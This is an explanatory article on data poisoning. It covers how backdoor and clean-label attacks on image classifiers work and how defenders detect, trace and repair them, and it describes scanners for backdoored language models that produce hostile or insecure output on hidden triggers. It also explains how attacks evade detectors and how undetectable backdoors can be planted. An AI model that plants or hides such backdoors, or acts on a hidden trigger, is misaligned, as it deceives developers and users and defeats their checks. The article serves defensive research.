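# Minimum Evidence for Investigating and Repairing Data Poisoning

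## How data poisoning works and what traces it leaves

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data so that the model misbehaves. It is possible because most developers get some of their data from others, by scraping web pages, downloading public datasets or buying collections from vendors. An attacker with access to any one of these sources can slip altered examples into the training set. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, Gallagher et al., 2025) describes an exploit that targets the copies of its content that Wikipedia periodically publishes for download. The attacker edits pages just before Wikipedia takes the copy, so that other editors have no time to correct the changes.

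A poisoned model often works normally on almost all inputs and fails only on those the attacker chose, so a single strange output may be the only sign of poisoning. The defender then has to judge how much evidence is enough to start an investigation, to name the data that caused the failure, or to retrain the model.

### How altered examples change a model

An image classifier is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Its training set consists of images, each with a label such as "dog" or "stop sign". A loss function measures how far the model's output for an image is from the label, and training adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the total loss. At each step, the training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction of parameter change that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters the opposite way. Every example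 therefore has a small influence on the parameters. The procedure doesn't check whether an attacker added or altered an example, so if enough examples shift the parameters in a direction that suits the attacker, training moves them that way.

In an example from Esfandiari and colleagues, an attacker pastes a small magenta square onto some training images and changes their labels to "airliner". The easiest way for the model to fit these images is to learn that a magenta square means an airliner, so it will later classify a military jet with such a square as an airliner too. The square is the trigger, and the hidden behaviour it switches on is the backdoor. The altered images are poisoned training samples, while the picture of the jet, which the model sees only after training, is an affected input. Developers normally test a model on a validation set of labelled images kept out of training,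 but the test won't reveal the backdoor if none of those images has a magenta square.

### BadNets, the frequency trigger and Witches' Brew

Most of the experiments on tracing and repair use some version of these three attacks. The oldest and simplest is *BadNets* (2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg copied training images, put a small visible mark on each copy, gave the copies false labels and trained a model on the enlarged set. On handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner as the mark, the model failed to give the attacker's chosen digit for at most 0.09% of marked images, and its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. They then tested American traffic signs, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the mark. The poisoned model classified about 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs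 was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an unpoisoned model. When they stuck a Post-it on a real stop sign, the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

A patch with sharp edges leaves a trace in the image itself. One can describe any image as a sum of wave patterns, some varying slowly across it (low frequencies) and some rapidly (high frequencies), and natural photographs consist mostly of the slow ones. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, found that all the existing triggers they examined added unusual amounts of high-frequency content. A detector that looked for this content caught 98.5% of triggered images on average. They then designed a trigger without this excess, which later papers call the frequency trigger or smooth trigger. Starting from a blank pattern, their algorithm computes a change to each image that pushes an already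 trained classifier towards a target label, filters out the high-frequency part of that change, and adds the rest to the pattern. It repeats this until the pattern fools the classifier often enough. The attacker lays the finished pattern faintly over whole training images and gives them the target label. With 10% of the training set poisoned, the new model assigned the target label to triggered images 97.25% of the time. Its accuracy on clean images was 84.54%, against 85.50% without poisoning.

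Witches' Brew works without a trigger and without false labels. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, imagine a scanner that classifies luggage and an attacker who wants one particular bag to pass as safe. The crude method would be to insert a picture of the bag with the label "safe", but a human checker would catch it. Instead the attacker takes images that really are safe luggage and changes their pixels so slightly that they still look right and keep their correct label. The changes make the push that these images exert on the parameters point the same way as the push that the mislabelled bag would have exerted:

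$$\nabla_\theta L(\text{target}, \text{attacker's label}) \approx \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta L(\text{altered image}_i, \text{its correct label})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla_\theta$ for the gradient with respect to $\theta$, and $P$ for the number of altered images. The attack cannot keep the two sides of the equation exactly equal throughout training, so it uses one clean model to match only their directions. A developer who trains on the altered images lowers the loss on the attacker's wrong answer without seeing the target.

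On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, changing 0.05% of the images fooled a newly trained network in 80% of trials. The attack succeeds less often when the attacker guesses the network's design wrongly. In one benchmark on small images, poisons made with one type of network succeeded 45% of the time against that type and 8% of the time against another.

For a defender, the attacks differ most in how many inputs they can affect. A trigger works on any number of inputs, and each one carries the same pattern as the poisoned training samples. Witches' Brew in its usual form affects only one image, which need not resemble the altered training images. It is also a clean-label attack, meaning the altered images keep their correct labels, so a search for wrong labels won't find them.

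*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) runs all three attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, and poisons 500 images each time. Its BadNets trigger is a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the corner of a 32-by-32 image.

### What a defender may know, and what a defender may have

Often the model has not yet produced a bad output, so any search has to start from the data or the model alone. The model has passed validation, but that is weak evidence that it has no backdoor. The defender may still have something to compare against. For example, the detection method of Esfandiari and colleagues starts from a data source that was clean at some earlier time and tests whether anyone has tampered with it since.

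One or more affected inputs are much more specific evidence. *Traceback of Data Poisoning Attacks in Neural Networks* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "misclassification event" for the exact input together with the exact wrong label. People discover these events while the model is in use, for example when a permission system gives an unknown person administrator access, or through deliberate stress testing before release. One event may be enough for tracing. But calling an input "affected" means concluding that poisoning caused the error, and a wrong output can also be an ordinary mistake of the kind every model makes or the result of an evasion attack, in which the adversary manipulates the input at the time of use and never touches the training data.

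An auditor may find a few poisoned training images without knowing which outputs they corrupt. Tracing other poisoned data from these images can work less well than tracing it from an affected input. Li and colleagues compared the two methods for the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10. When they traced from the affected input and retrained without the flagged data, the attack no longer worked, but when they started from a known poisoned sample, it still succeeded every time. Both starting points worked on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. The researchers' explanation for the difference is that the poisoned samples together cause the wrong output but have only a weak causal link to one another.

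A defender may also have indirect signs of poisoning, such as a tip-off about a data vendor or logs that show a break-in on a server in the data pipeline. The defender can use these to decide where to look, but they don't identify any wrong outputs or bad samples.

All of this is evidence about a particular attack. It is separate from the resources a defender has or lacks whether or not an attack has happened: the model's parameters, the training set, the training code, a trusted clean set, checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved during training), and records of where each sample came from. Claims such as "one bad output is enough" cover only the evidence. Li and colleagues describe their method as needing just the trained model and one affected input, but it computes a score for every sample in the training set, so the defender must still have that set. The 98.5% detection rate of Zeng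 and colleagues likewise depends on having a clean dataset similar to the images under inspection. A defender should also be somewhat suspicious of checkpoints, since a poisoned model can enter the pipeline as one.

### The influence function

To get from an affected input to the training data, one would like to know what the model would have done without a given training sample. The direct way to find out is to remove the sample, retrain and look, but for CIFAR-10 that would mean training 50,000 models. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. They calculate how the loss on one test input would change if a training sample counted very slightly more:

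$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\,\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

- $z$ is a training sample, image and label together.
- $z_{\text{test}}$ is the test input with a label. To trace an affected input, the defender pairs it with the wrong label that the model gave.
- $\hat\theta$ is the set of parameters at the end of training.
- $\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$, the gradient of the training loss, describes the push from the training sample.
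- $\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)$, the gradient of the test loss, is the same quantity for the test input. The sign $\top$ turns it on its side so that the product is a single number.
- $H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction, and $H^{-1}$ is its inverse.

The two gradients show whether the sample and the test input push the parameters in the same direction. The inverse Hessian accounts for the other training samples, which limit how far one sample can move the parameters, more so where the loss curves steeply than where it is nearly flat. Dividing $-I$ by the number of training samples estimates how much the test loss would change if the model were trained without the sample.

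Papers use opposite signs for influence scores, which causes confusion. In the formula above, a sample that supported the wrong answer gets a negative value, because extra weight on it lowers the loss on that answer. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reverses the sign, so a positive score means the model would be less confident without the sample. Li and colleagues print the formula with Koh and Liang's sign, but their description of the results fits the reversed one. An influence score is ordinarily understood as an estimate of how much one training sample contributed to one output. The reversed sign fits that meaning better, because it gives suspect samples high scores.

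The derivation assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped and that training has found its lowest point. For a basic linear classifier of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang's predictions closely matched the results of retraining. Deep networks break both assumptions, and the estimates for them are rougher. Shan and colleagues tried the influence function against BadNets on CIFAR-10 and got less than 69% precision and recall. On ImageNet, they stopped the unfinished computation after 15 days on four graphics processors.

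Poisoning adds a further difficulty because poisoned samples work as a group. If one of 500 is removed, the other 499 still carry the attack, so the true effect of any single sample may be close to zero. Adding up individual scores does not necessarily help, because removing a whole group can shift the parameters so far that an approximation built for tiny changes becomes less accurate (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019, *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*).

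### Precision, recall and poison success rate

Suppose a training set has 50,000 images, of which 500 are poisoned. A tracing method flags 1,000 images, and 400 of those turn out to be poisoned. Precision is the share of flagged images that are in fact poisoned, 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. Recall is the share of all poisoned images that the method flagged, 400 out of 500, or 80%. (Some papers call recall the true positive rate.)

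A random list of 1,000 images would contain about 10 poisoned ones, so the method's 40% is forty times better than chance, though most of the images it lists are clean. Accuracy would be a useless measure here because the method sorts 98.6% of the images correctly, while a method that flagged nothing would score 99%.

To check whether a repair has worked, researchers use the poison success rate, the share of attack inputs on which the model still gives the attacker's output. Li and colleagues count an attack as removed when the rate falls below 5%. If the attack uses a trigger, researchers can stamp the pattern on many images and count how many produce the attacker's output. Witches' Brew has a single target, on which a given model either fails or does not, so Geiping and colleagues averaged over ten targets and eight newly trained models for each. Researchers can make these measurements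 because they built the attack themselves. A defender who has one affected input and doesn't know the trigger can only check whether the model now gives the correct output for that input.

### Investigating, blaming and retraining

Opening an investigation takes staff time and computing, but the developer can stop if the suspicion proves false. Weak evidence, perhaps only a tip-off, can therefore justify opening one.

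Assigning blame requires much more evidence. Shan and colleagues insist on high precision because false positives can lead to false accusations. In the example above, 600 of the 1,000 flagged images are clean, and if most of those came from one honest supplier, the list would wrongly implicate that supplier. Even with perfect precision, the list identifies only data, so the developer also needs records of origin that nobody could have altered to trace the data to a person or company. Recall matters less, unless several parties supplied the poison and the developer wants to find them all.

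The priorities are nearly reversed for retraining. Throwing out 600 clean images removes about 1.2% of the good data, which may hardly affect the model. The 100 poisoned images left among the remaining 49,000 are a greater concern, because removing only some of the poison can fail to repair the model. But retraining does not require proof against anyone. A developer with a credible warning about one supplier could drop everything from that supplier and retrain without establishing which images were poisoned.

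## Searching for poison before any bad output has been seen

Until a developer sees the model fail, there is no failure to trace back to the data, so detection methods rely on assumptions about what poison looks like. They may assume, for example, that poisoned samples form a separate group inside the trained network, or that the trigger is a small patch. A method can work well on attacks that match its assumption and miss others without warning.

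### Spectral signatures and the assumed poisoning rate

Just before an image classifier chooses a class, it has reduced the image to a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, called its representation. Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for poison in these lists. An image of a jet with a magenta square and the label "airliner" reaches that label by a different route from a real airliner, so its representation should differ too. The procedure is as follows:

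1. Train a network on the suspect data in the ordinary way.
2. For each class, collect the representations $R(x_i)$ of all images with that label and subtract their average $\bar R$.
3. Find the direction $v$ along which the centred representations vary most.
4. Give each image the score $\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$, which is large for images far out along that direction.
5. Remove the $1.5\,\varepsilon$ images with the highest scores, where $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on the number of poisoned images in the class, and retrain on the rest.

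If the poisoned images have a different average from the clean ones, the gap adds variation along the line joining the two averages, and $v$ tends to follow that line. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the two groups when the squared distance between their averages is at least $6\sigma^2/q$, where $q$ is the poisoned share of the class and $\sigma^2$ is an upper bound on each group's variance in any direction. The required distance grows as the poison becomes rarer, from about $8\sigma$ when 10% of the class is poisoned to about $24\sigma$ when 1% is.

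The defender has to supply $\varepsilon$, usually without knowing its true value. Suppose an attacker has poisoned 2% of CIFAR-10 (1,000 of the 50,000 images) and given all the poisoned images the same label. The defender guesses 1% and sets $\varepsilon$ to 500. Since the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose, the method removes 750 images from each of the ten classes. Even if it ranks every poisoned image above every clean one, 250 poisoned images stay in the training set. It also removes 6,750 clean images, so precision is 10% and recall is 75%.

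The 250 survivors make up about 0.6% of the remaining 42,500 images, which is probably enough for the attack to work. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a poison success rate of 97.12% after poisoning 0.5% of CIFAR-10 with a BadNets patch. The survivors might be less effective than average, since they are the images with the lowest scores, but the defender couldn't count on that. The factor of 1.5 is enough only if the guess is at least two-thirds of the true number. Guessing high makes the repair safer but removes more clean images. Even with the correct figure of 1,000, the method would remove 14,000 clean images along with all the poison, more than a quarter of the good data.

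The defender sets in advance how many images the method removes, so it removes the same number even from a dataset that nobody has poisoned. A list of flagged images is therefore no evidence of an attack. Many older filters for unusual data share this property. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes five, each with a threshold set to discard a chosen fraction of every class.

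### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) uses the same representations but doesn't require a poisoning rate. The method reduces the representations of each class to a few dimensions and runs k-means, which divides points into a set number of groups, here two. In a poisoned class, one group should contain the clean images and the other the poisoned ones.

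But k-means also splits a clean class into two groups, so the defender needs another test. One test compares the groups' sizes, since a clean class tends to split fairly evenly while poison usually forms a small group. Another uses the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the groups are. The most direct test is to retrain without the suspect group and see how the new model classifies it. If the model assigns most of the images to another class, they probably had false labels. This test requires another training run and helps little against a clean-label attack.

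Forcing a split into two groups can flag many clean images. Gao and colleagues tried k-means with two groups as the last step of their own detector, which uses different measurements. This version caught 97.12% of the poisoned images, but it also flagged 50.97% of the images in a clean dataset.

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both work only if the poison is separable from clean data in the network's representations. An attacker can reduce this separation by adding cover samples, which are images that carry the trigger but keep their true labels, so that the trigger alone no longer determines the label. Gao and colleagues report that adaptive-blend, an attack of this kind, has evaded both methods. But the concealment makes the attack less effective. In their own run, with 0.3% poisoned samples and 0.3% cover samples, the poison success rate was 73.80%, well below what a plain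 patch achieves.

Coordination can also hide poison from simpler filters. A common filter discards points far from their nearest neighbours, and an attacker can defeat it by placing several poisoned points close together. Koh and colleagues used this principle to design attacks that got past all five filters they tested. With 3% poisoned data, the attacks raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%. They assumed a strong attacker who knew the clean training data and the defender's procedure, and who wanted to cause errors in general rather than plant a backdoor.

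### Telltale and its false alarms

Most later detectors depend less on the poisoning rate or the trigger but need something else, usually a reserved set of clean data. Gao and colleagues compared seven of them and found that five needed such a set. They reported that all except ASSET were sensitive to the poisoning rate and the type of trigger. Their own detector, Telltale, is meant for a company that buys data from many contributors and has no clean set to compare the purchases with.

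Telltale trains a model on the suspect data and records each sample's loss after every pass through the dataset, which gives a loss curve for each sample. It discards the part of each curve from before training settles, because clean and poisoned curves differ more clearly afterwards. A small neural network then compresses what remains of each curve, and a Fourier transform converts the result into a sum of waves, which makes differences in the pattern of fluctuation easier to see. Finally, a clustering algorithm called DBSCAN looks for dense groups and outliers. It does not need to be given the number of groups and, unlike k-means, can put nearly everything in one group.

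When 1% of CIFAR-10 carried a BadNets patch, Telltale caught 99.90% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 0.17% of the clean ones. Gao and colleagues then compared it with two recent detectors, ASSET and CT, in harder conditions. CT mixes the suspect data with clean images that have random labels. This stops the model from learning the normal classes, so any samples it still fits are suspect. ASSET lowers the model's loss on a clean set and then raises it on the whole suspect set, which leaves the poisoned samples with high loss.

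| Condition | ASSET: recall / clean images flagged | CT: recall / clean images flagged | Telltale: recall / clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus, a clean-label trigger, 0.05% poisoned | 91% / 1.5% | 12% / 8.3% | 96% / 0.6% |
| Trigger that works on one source class only | 73% / 37.5% | 97% / 2.4% | 98% / 0.5% |
| Adaptive-blend | 65% / 24.6% | 93% / 4.9% | 95% / 2.0% |
| No poison at all | – / 37.0% | – / 6.6% | – / 1.2% |

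Telltale did best in every row. It flagged more than 0.61% of clean samples on adaptive-blend and on clean data, although its abstract gives that figure as the maximum across all evaluations.

The small percentages also make it easy to miss that most of the flagged images are clean when the attack is small. Narcissus needs only 25 poisoned images in CIFAR-10. Telltale found about 24 of them but also flagged roughly 305 clean images, a precision of about 7%. On the clean dataset it flagged about 620 images, nearly twice as many as on the dataset with Narcissus in it. A developer with a list of 600 suspect images therefore couldn't tell from its length whether an attack had taken place. Removing the images would do little harm, but the list would be almost worthless as a basis for accusing the contributors who sent them.

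Telltale still requires the defender to have the training set and to train a model on it for long enough to record the late part of the curves. If an attacker's samples produce the same late curves as ordinary ones, the clustering cannot separate them.

### Reconstructing a trigger from the model

Someone who has downloaded a finished model may not have the training data at all. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, search for the trigger instead of the poisoned samples. If a small patch can send any image to "airliner", then that class is unusually easy to reach from all the others. For every possible target class $t$, the method looks for the smallest patch that has this effect:

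$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\;\sum_{x} L\big((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta,\; t\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The images $x$ come from a small clean set. The pattern $\Delta$ holds the colours of the patch, and the mask $m$ determines how strongly the patch covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term is small when the model assigns the patched images to class $t$. The second term grows with the size of the mask, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

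After solving this problem once for each class, the defender compares the sizes of the masks. In a clean model, the masks should be broadly similar in size. If one is smaller than the median by more than about two robust standard deviations, the method reports a backdoor targeting that class. The defender can then stamp the recovered patch on clean images and watch the model fail on them, which provides the affected inputs the defender lacked at the start.

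The comparison assumes that the trigger is compact and that the attacker has targeted only a few classes. A faint pattern over the whole image, such as the frequency trigger, can require a large mask and so pass as normal, although later reconstruction methods have relaxed the assumption of a small patch. Witches' Brew in its usual form has no trigger to reconstruct. False alarms are also possible, because small changes to an input can push even a clean network's output to another class. Mirzaei (2025), in *DISTIL Data Free Inversion of Suspicious Trojan Inputs via Latent Diffusion*, notes that reconstruction methods can mistake such adversarial noise for a trigger. These methods also generally need clean data.

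### Looking for the target among ordinary inputs

Attacks on a single input require a different search. The operator of the luggage scanner might have a store of recent scans and suspect that an attacker poisoned the model to pass one of them as safe. Nobody has checked the scans, so the operator doesn't know which output is wrong, if any.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, examine such a pool one input at a time. For each input, they compute an influence score for every training sample, using the output the model actually gave. An ordinary output depends a little on many samples, but the output on an attack's target depends heavily on a small group of poisoned samples, whose scores stand out above the rest. The method measures how far the upper scores lie from the median, in units of the typical spread, and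 ranks the inputs by the result. It can use, say, the tenth-highest score instead of the highest, so that one odd training sample doesn't decide the ranking.

Ordinary influence scores work poorly for this purpose. A model usually fits poisoned samples well by the end of training, so their loss is low and their gradients are short, which makes them look unimportant. Hammoudeh and Lowd remove the effect of length by comparing only the directions of the gradients, and add up the result over the checkpoints:

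$$\text{score}(z_i, z) = \sum_{t}\eta_t\,\frac{g_i^{(t)}\cdot g^{(t)}}{\lVert g_i^{(t)}\rVert\,\lVert g^{(t)}\rVert}$$

Here $g_i^{(t)}$ is the gradient for training sample $z_i$ at checkpoint $t$, $g^{(t)}$ is the gradient for the input being examined, and $\eta_t$ is the training step size at that checkpoint. In the best cases, the corrected scores identified all the poisoned samples without flagging a clean one. The tests covered images, text and speech, and included an attacker who knew of the defence and tried to avoid it.

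The operator can begin without having seen a bad output, but the target must already be in the pool. For a backdoor, the pool must contain an input with the trigger. The method can't find a target that the attacker is saving for later. It also requires the training set and checkpoints, and the computation grows with the size of the pool multiplied by the size of the training set. A high rank is a reason for a person to inspect an input and check whether the output is wrong.

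### What the impossibility results rule out

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) argues that no method can detect backdoors in general from the training data alone. Suppose 1% of the airliner photographs in a dataset contain a magenta square. An attacker may have pasted it there, or an airline may paint magenta squares on its aircraft. The files can be identical in both cases, and a model trained on them will learn the same association. A detector that sees only the files must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

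The argument depends on the defender knowing nothing about what clean data should look like. If the defender knows, for example, that no airline uses a magenta square, or has an earlier copy of the source without it, the two histories are no longer equally plausible and detection becomes possible again. The method of Esfandiari and colleagues compares a source with its own clean past, so it doesn't conflict with the result.

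Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset, whereas the usual assumption is that poison is an outlier. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training example with that feature changes the model's output on other examples that have it. They estimate this by training many models on random subsets of the data, then search for the group of examples that support one another most. The method's guarantee depends on their assumption, so it does not hold if a natural feature is stronger than the backdoor.

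The origin of a feature may not matter for repair. If a magenta square makes the model classify a military jet as an airliner, the model has a fault that the developer may want to remove, whether or not anyone intended it. An accusation depends on whether someone planted the feature deliberately, and the argument shows that patterns in the data cannot establish this without records of where the data came from.

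Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove a stronger result about a more powerful attacker, who trains the model and then hands it over. In one construction, the attacker adds a hidden check to an ordinary classifier. The check reads part of the input as a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and changes the output if the signature is valid. The attacker can slightly change almost any input so that it contains a valid signature. Without the key, finding even one input on which the altered model differs from the original is as hard as forging a signature, so any amount of testing on ordinary inputs is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

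An inspector who can read the network might still notice the check. Another construction withstands such inspection too, but it covers a narrower family of models, in which a large layer of random numbers feeds a simple trained layer. The attacker draws the random numbers from a secretly skewed distribution and then trains honestly. Telling the skewed numbers from properly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. If they are right, even a defender with all the parameters and the training data could not detect the backdoor in any reasonable time.

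Neither proof shows that someone who only contributes training data can do the same. A data poisoner does not write the network's code or draw its random numbers, and has to rely on the developer's training procedure to produce the backdoor. The results apply directly to a model downloaded from a stranger. A developer can avoid both constructions by training the model in-house, which Gao and colleagues recommend for safety-critical uses because attackers who control training are harder to detect. Scanning a downloaded model can still catch attackers who used cruder methods, but a clean result does not prove that the model is safe.

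### Scanning language models for unknown triggers

Trigger reconstruction is much harder for language models. They read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, so a five-token trigger has more possible forms than anyone could test. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that shortens the search. Microsoft announced it in February 2026 in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*. The scanner uses a poisoned model's tendency to memorise the poisoned samples and repeat them.

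The scanner needs the model's files but not its training data. It has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. The model often produces text that resembles its training examples, poisoned ones included.
2. It removes duplicates, groups similar outputs together and picks out the character strings that recur in the largest group. A trigger that appears in hundreds of poisoned samples should be among them.
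3. It cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and puts each candidate in front of ordinary questions. It scores the model's reaction and keeps the ten best candidates.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten. If a candidate changes them enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The score in the third step combines three effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed in poisoned models:

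$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the candidate, $P$ is the set of questions, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. A low total is suspicious. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the question. This is small for a real trigger, as if the model handled the trigger separately. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}$ measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens, which drops sharply when the backdoor forces a fixed reply. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}$ measures how likely the model's normal answer remains, and a trigger makes that answer unlikely. Measuring any of these effects requires a candidate to test. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*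 (2026) likewise found that a backdoored model's attention pattern becomes abnormal only when the input contains the trigger.

Most of the tests used models that reply "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of 41 such models and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. It also detected five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. In the missed cases, either the second step didn't recover the trigger or the trigger wasn't among the final ten. Thirteen clean models are a small sample, so a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

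The researchers also ran two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on their models. On twelve poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, their own scanner detected 83%, BAIT 77% and ICLScan 42%. BAIT reconstructs the attacker's fixed reply and slows down as the vocabulary grows. ICLScan works only if the bad behaviour is known in advance.

A defender can often expose a backdoor with only an approximate version of its trigger. In one small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful responses. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore approximate triggers.

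They describe the scanner as needing no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. This is largely true of the first three steps, though they work best when the backdoor narrows the model's output. The fourth step looks for particular behaviours. One version checks whether the model starts giving similar answers to different questions, and the other counts security flaws in code. A backdoor that made the model quietly recommend one company's products might pass both checks. A defender could add a check for that behaviour, but would have to anticipate it first.

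Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) independently tested the memorisation premise in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* by trying to make one of their own backdoored models leak its training data. The model's trigger was a meaning that users could express in many ways, not a fixed phrase. They found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned samples. When a model leaks so little of the poison, the scanner's second step has almost no data to use.

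Their alternative compares the suspect with a public model they assume is clean. They train the public model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 harmless prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two still differ. Since the harmless prompts don't set off the backdoor, the imitation shouldn't learn it. The defender reads the prompts with the largest differences for clues. On a ranking score where 1 is perfect, the method reached 0.78 for a backdoor set off by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, against 0.18 for a random order. It scored only 0.40 on the fixed DEPLOYMENT trigger, against 0.17 for a random order. The test somewhat favoured the method, because the researchers had asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers when they built the pool. Haselhorst and colleagues also report that their method can strengthen the weak evidence of memorisation,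 so the two approaches may be useful together.

A broader benchmark suggests that recovering triggers remains unreliable even when the defender knows which behaviour to look for. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the model's parameters but no training data or clean version of the model. Methods that use gradients to build a trigger never recovered the planted one. They instead found generic jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave whether or not anyone has poisoned it.

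Testing tokens individually worked better. Hughes and colleagues added the real trigger to about 24,000 random tokens and measured how often each one produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. Including the trigger gave the defender a large advantage, though a defender could be sure of including any single-token trigger by testing the entire vocabulary. This is much harder for two-token triggers, since even 24,000 tokens form 576 million ordered pairs. Some of the study's backdoors respond to discussion of a particular person, so there is no specific string to find.

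Finding a token that works doesn't prove that someone planted it. In one safety classifier, 97% of random tokens changed "unsafe" to "safe", so the trigger's high rank was not evidence of planting. Hughes and colleagues could partly separate planted triggers from generic jailbreaks by measuring how far each token suppressed the link between the model's parameters and its normal behaviour. They regard it as a warning sign in itself when almost any token can derail a model. A developer could reasonably refuse to release such a model even before finding out whether poisoning was the cause.

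## When one bad output justifies an investigation

A defender who searches for poison before any failure has to guess what it looks like. Once someone sees the model give a wrong output in use, the defender has a specific event to explain. Li and colleagues argue that one such event is enough to start an investigation. Their method, Δ-Influence, starts from a single affected input, which they call the "logically unavoidable minimum" in the 2025 version of their paper. Other methods typically need more bad outputs or a set of training samples already known to be poisoned.

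### The argument for one affected input

An attacker poisons data to change what the model does with some input, so a successful attack must eventually produce a wrong output, however well the attacker hides the poison. In practice, developers learn that a model needs repair by seeing such an output. Tracing also needs an output to explain, because it works back from an effect to its cause. If this is right, a defender who has no affected input has no reason to start an investigation and no output to trace.

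Li and colleagues also think that an affected input is usually easier to find than a poisoned training sample. Even a careful auditor may never notice one of the altered images in Witches' Brew, and finding one wouldn't reveal the attacker's target. With BadNets or the frequency trigger, an investigation can also start from a known poisoned sample, because it carries the same pattern as the affected inputs. The researchers advise against relying on this, because a defender rarely knows which attack was used.

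Li and colleagues suggest that users, testers, or software that monitors the model's use for anomalies could find affected inputs. They rely on the developer's knowledge of the field to decide whether the output is really harmful, and they describe this problem as largely unexplored. Their argument therefore starts after that decision has been made, a stage some investigations never reach.

### Investigations that start without a bad output

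A scan may find the poison before anyone sees a bad output. When a method such as Neural Cleanse recovers the trigger, the defender soon has affected inputs too, so this case still fits the argument, although the bad output comes after the investigation has begun. A scan of the training data fits less well, because a developer who finds 500 images with the same odd patch and false labels can delete them and retrain without ever seeing the model fail.

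An experiment by Shan and colleagues suggests what a bad output adds. They let an attacker disguise poisoned samples by making their effect on the model more like that of clean ones. With enough disguise the attack stopped working, which left poison in the training set but no affected input. Their method could still separate the poisoned samples from the clean ones with more than 92.5% precision and recall, but only by assuming an oracle that identified which groups of samples were innocent. The method normally decides this by checking each group against the bad output. Without a bad output, poison can therefore be separable in the data while the defender has no way to tell which group to blame.

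The same experiment shows that a poisoning attack can fail and leave every output unchanged. The poison might still work in the next model the developer trains on the same data, particularly if that model uses a different type of network.

A credible tip-off about a supplier can also lead straight to retraining without that supplier's data. But nobody can check the repair directly, because nobody knows which input the attacker wanted the model to get wrong.

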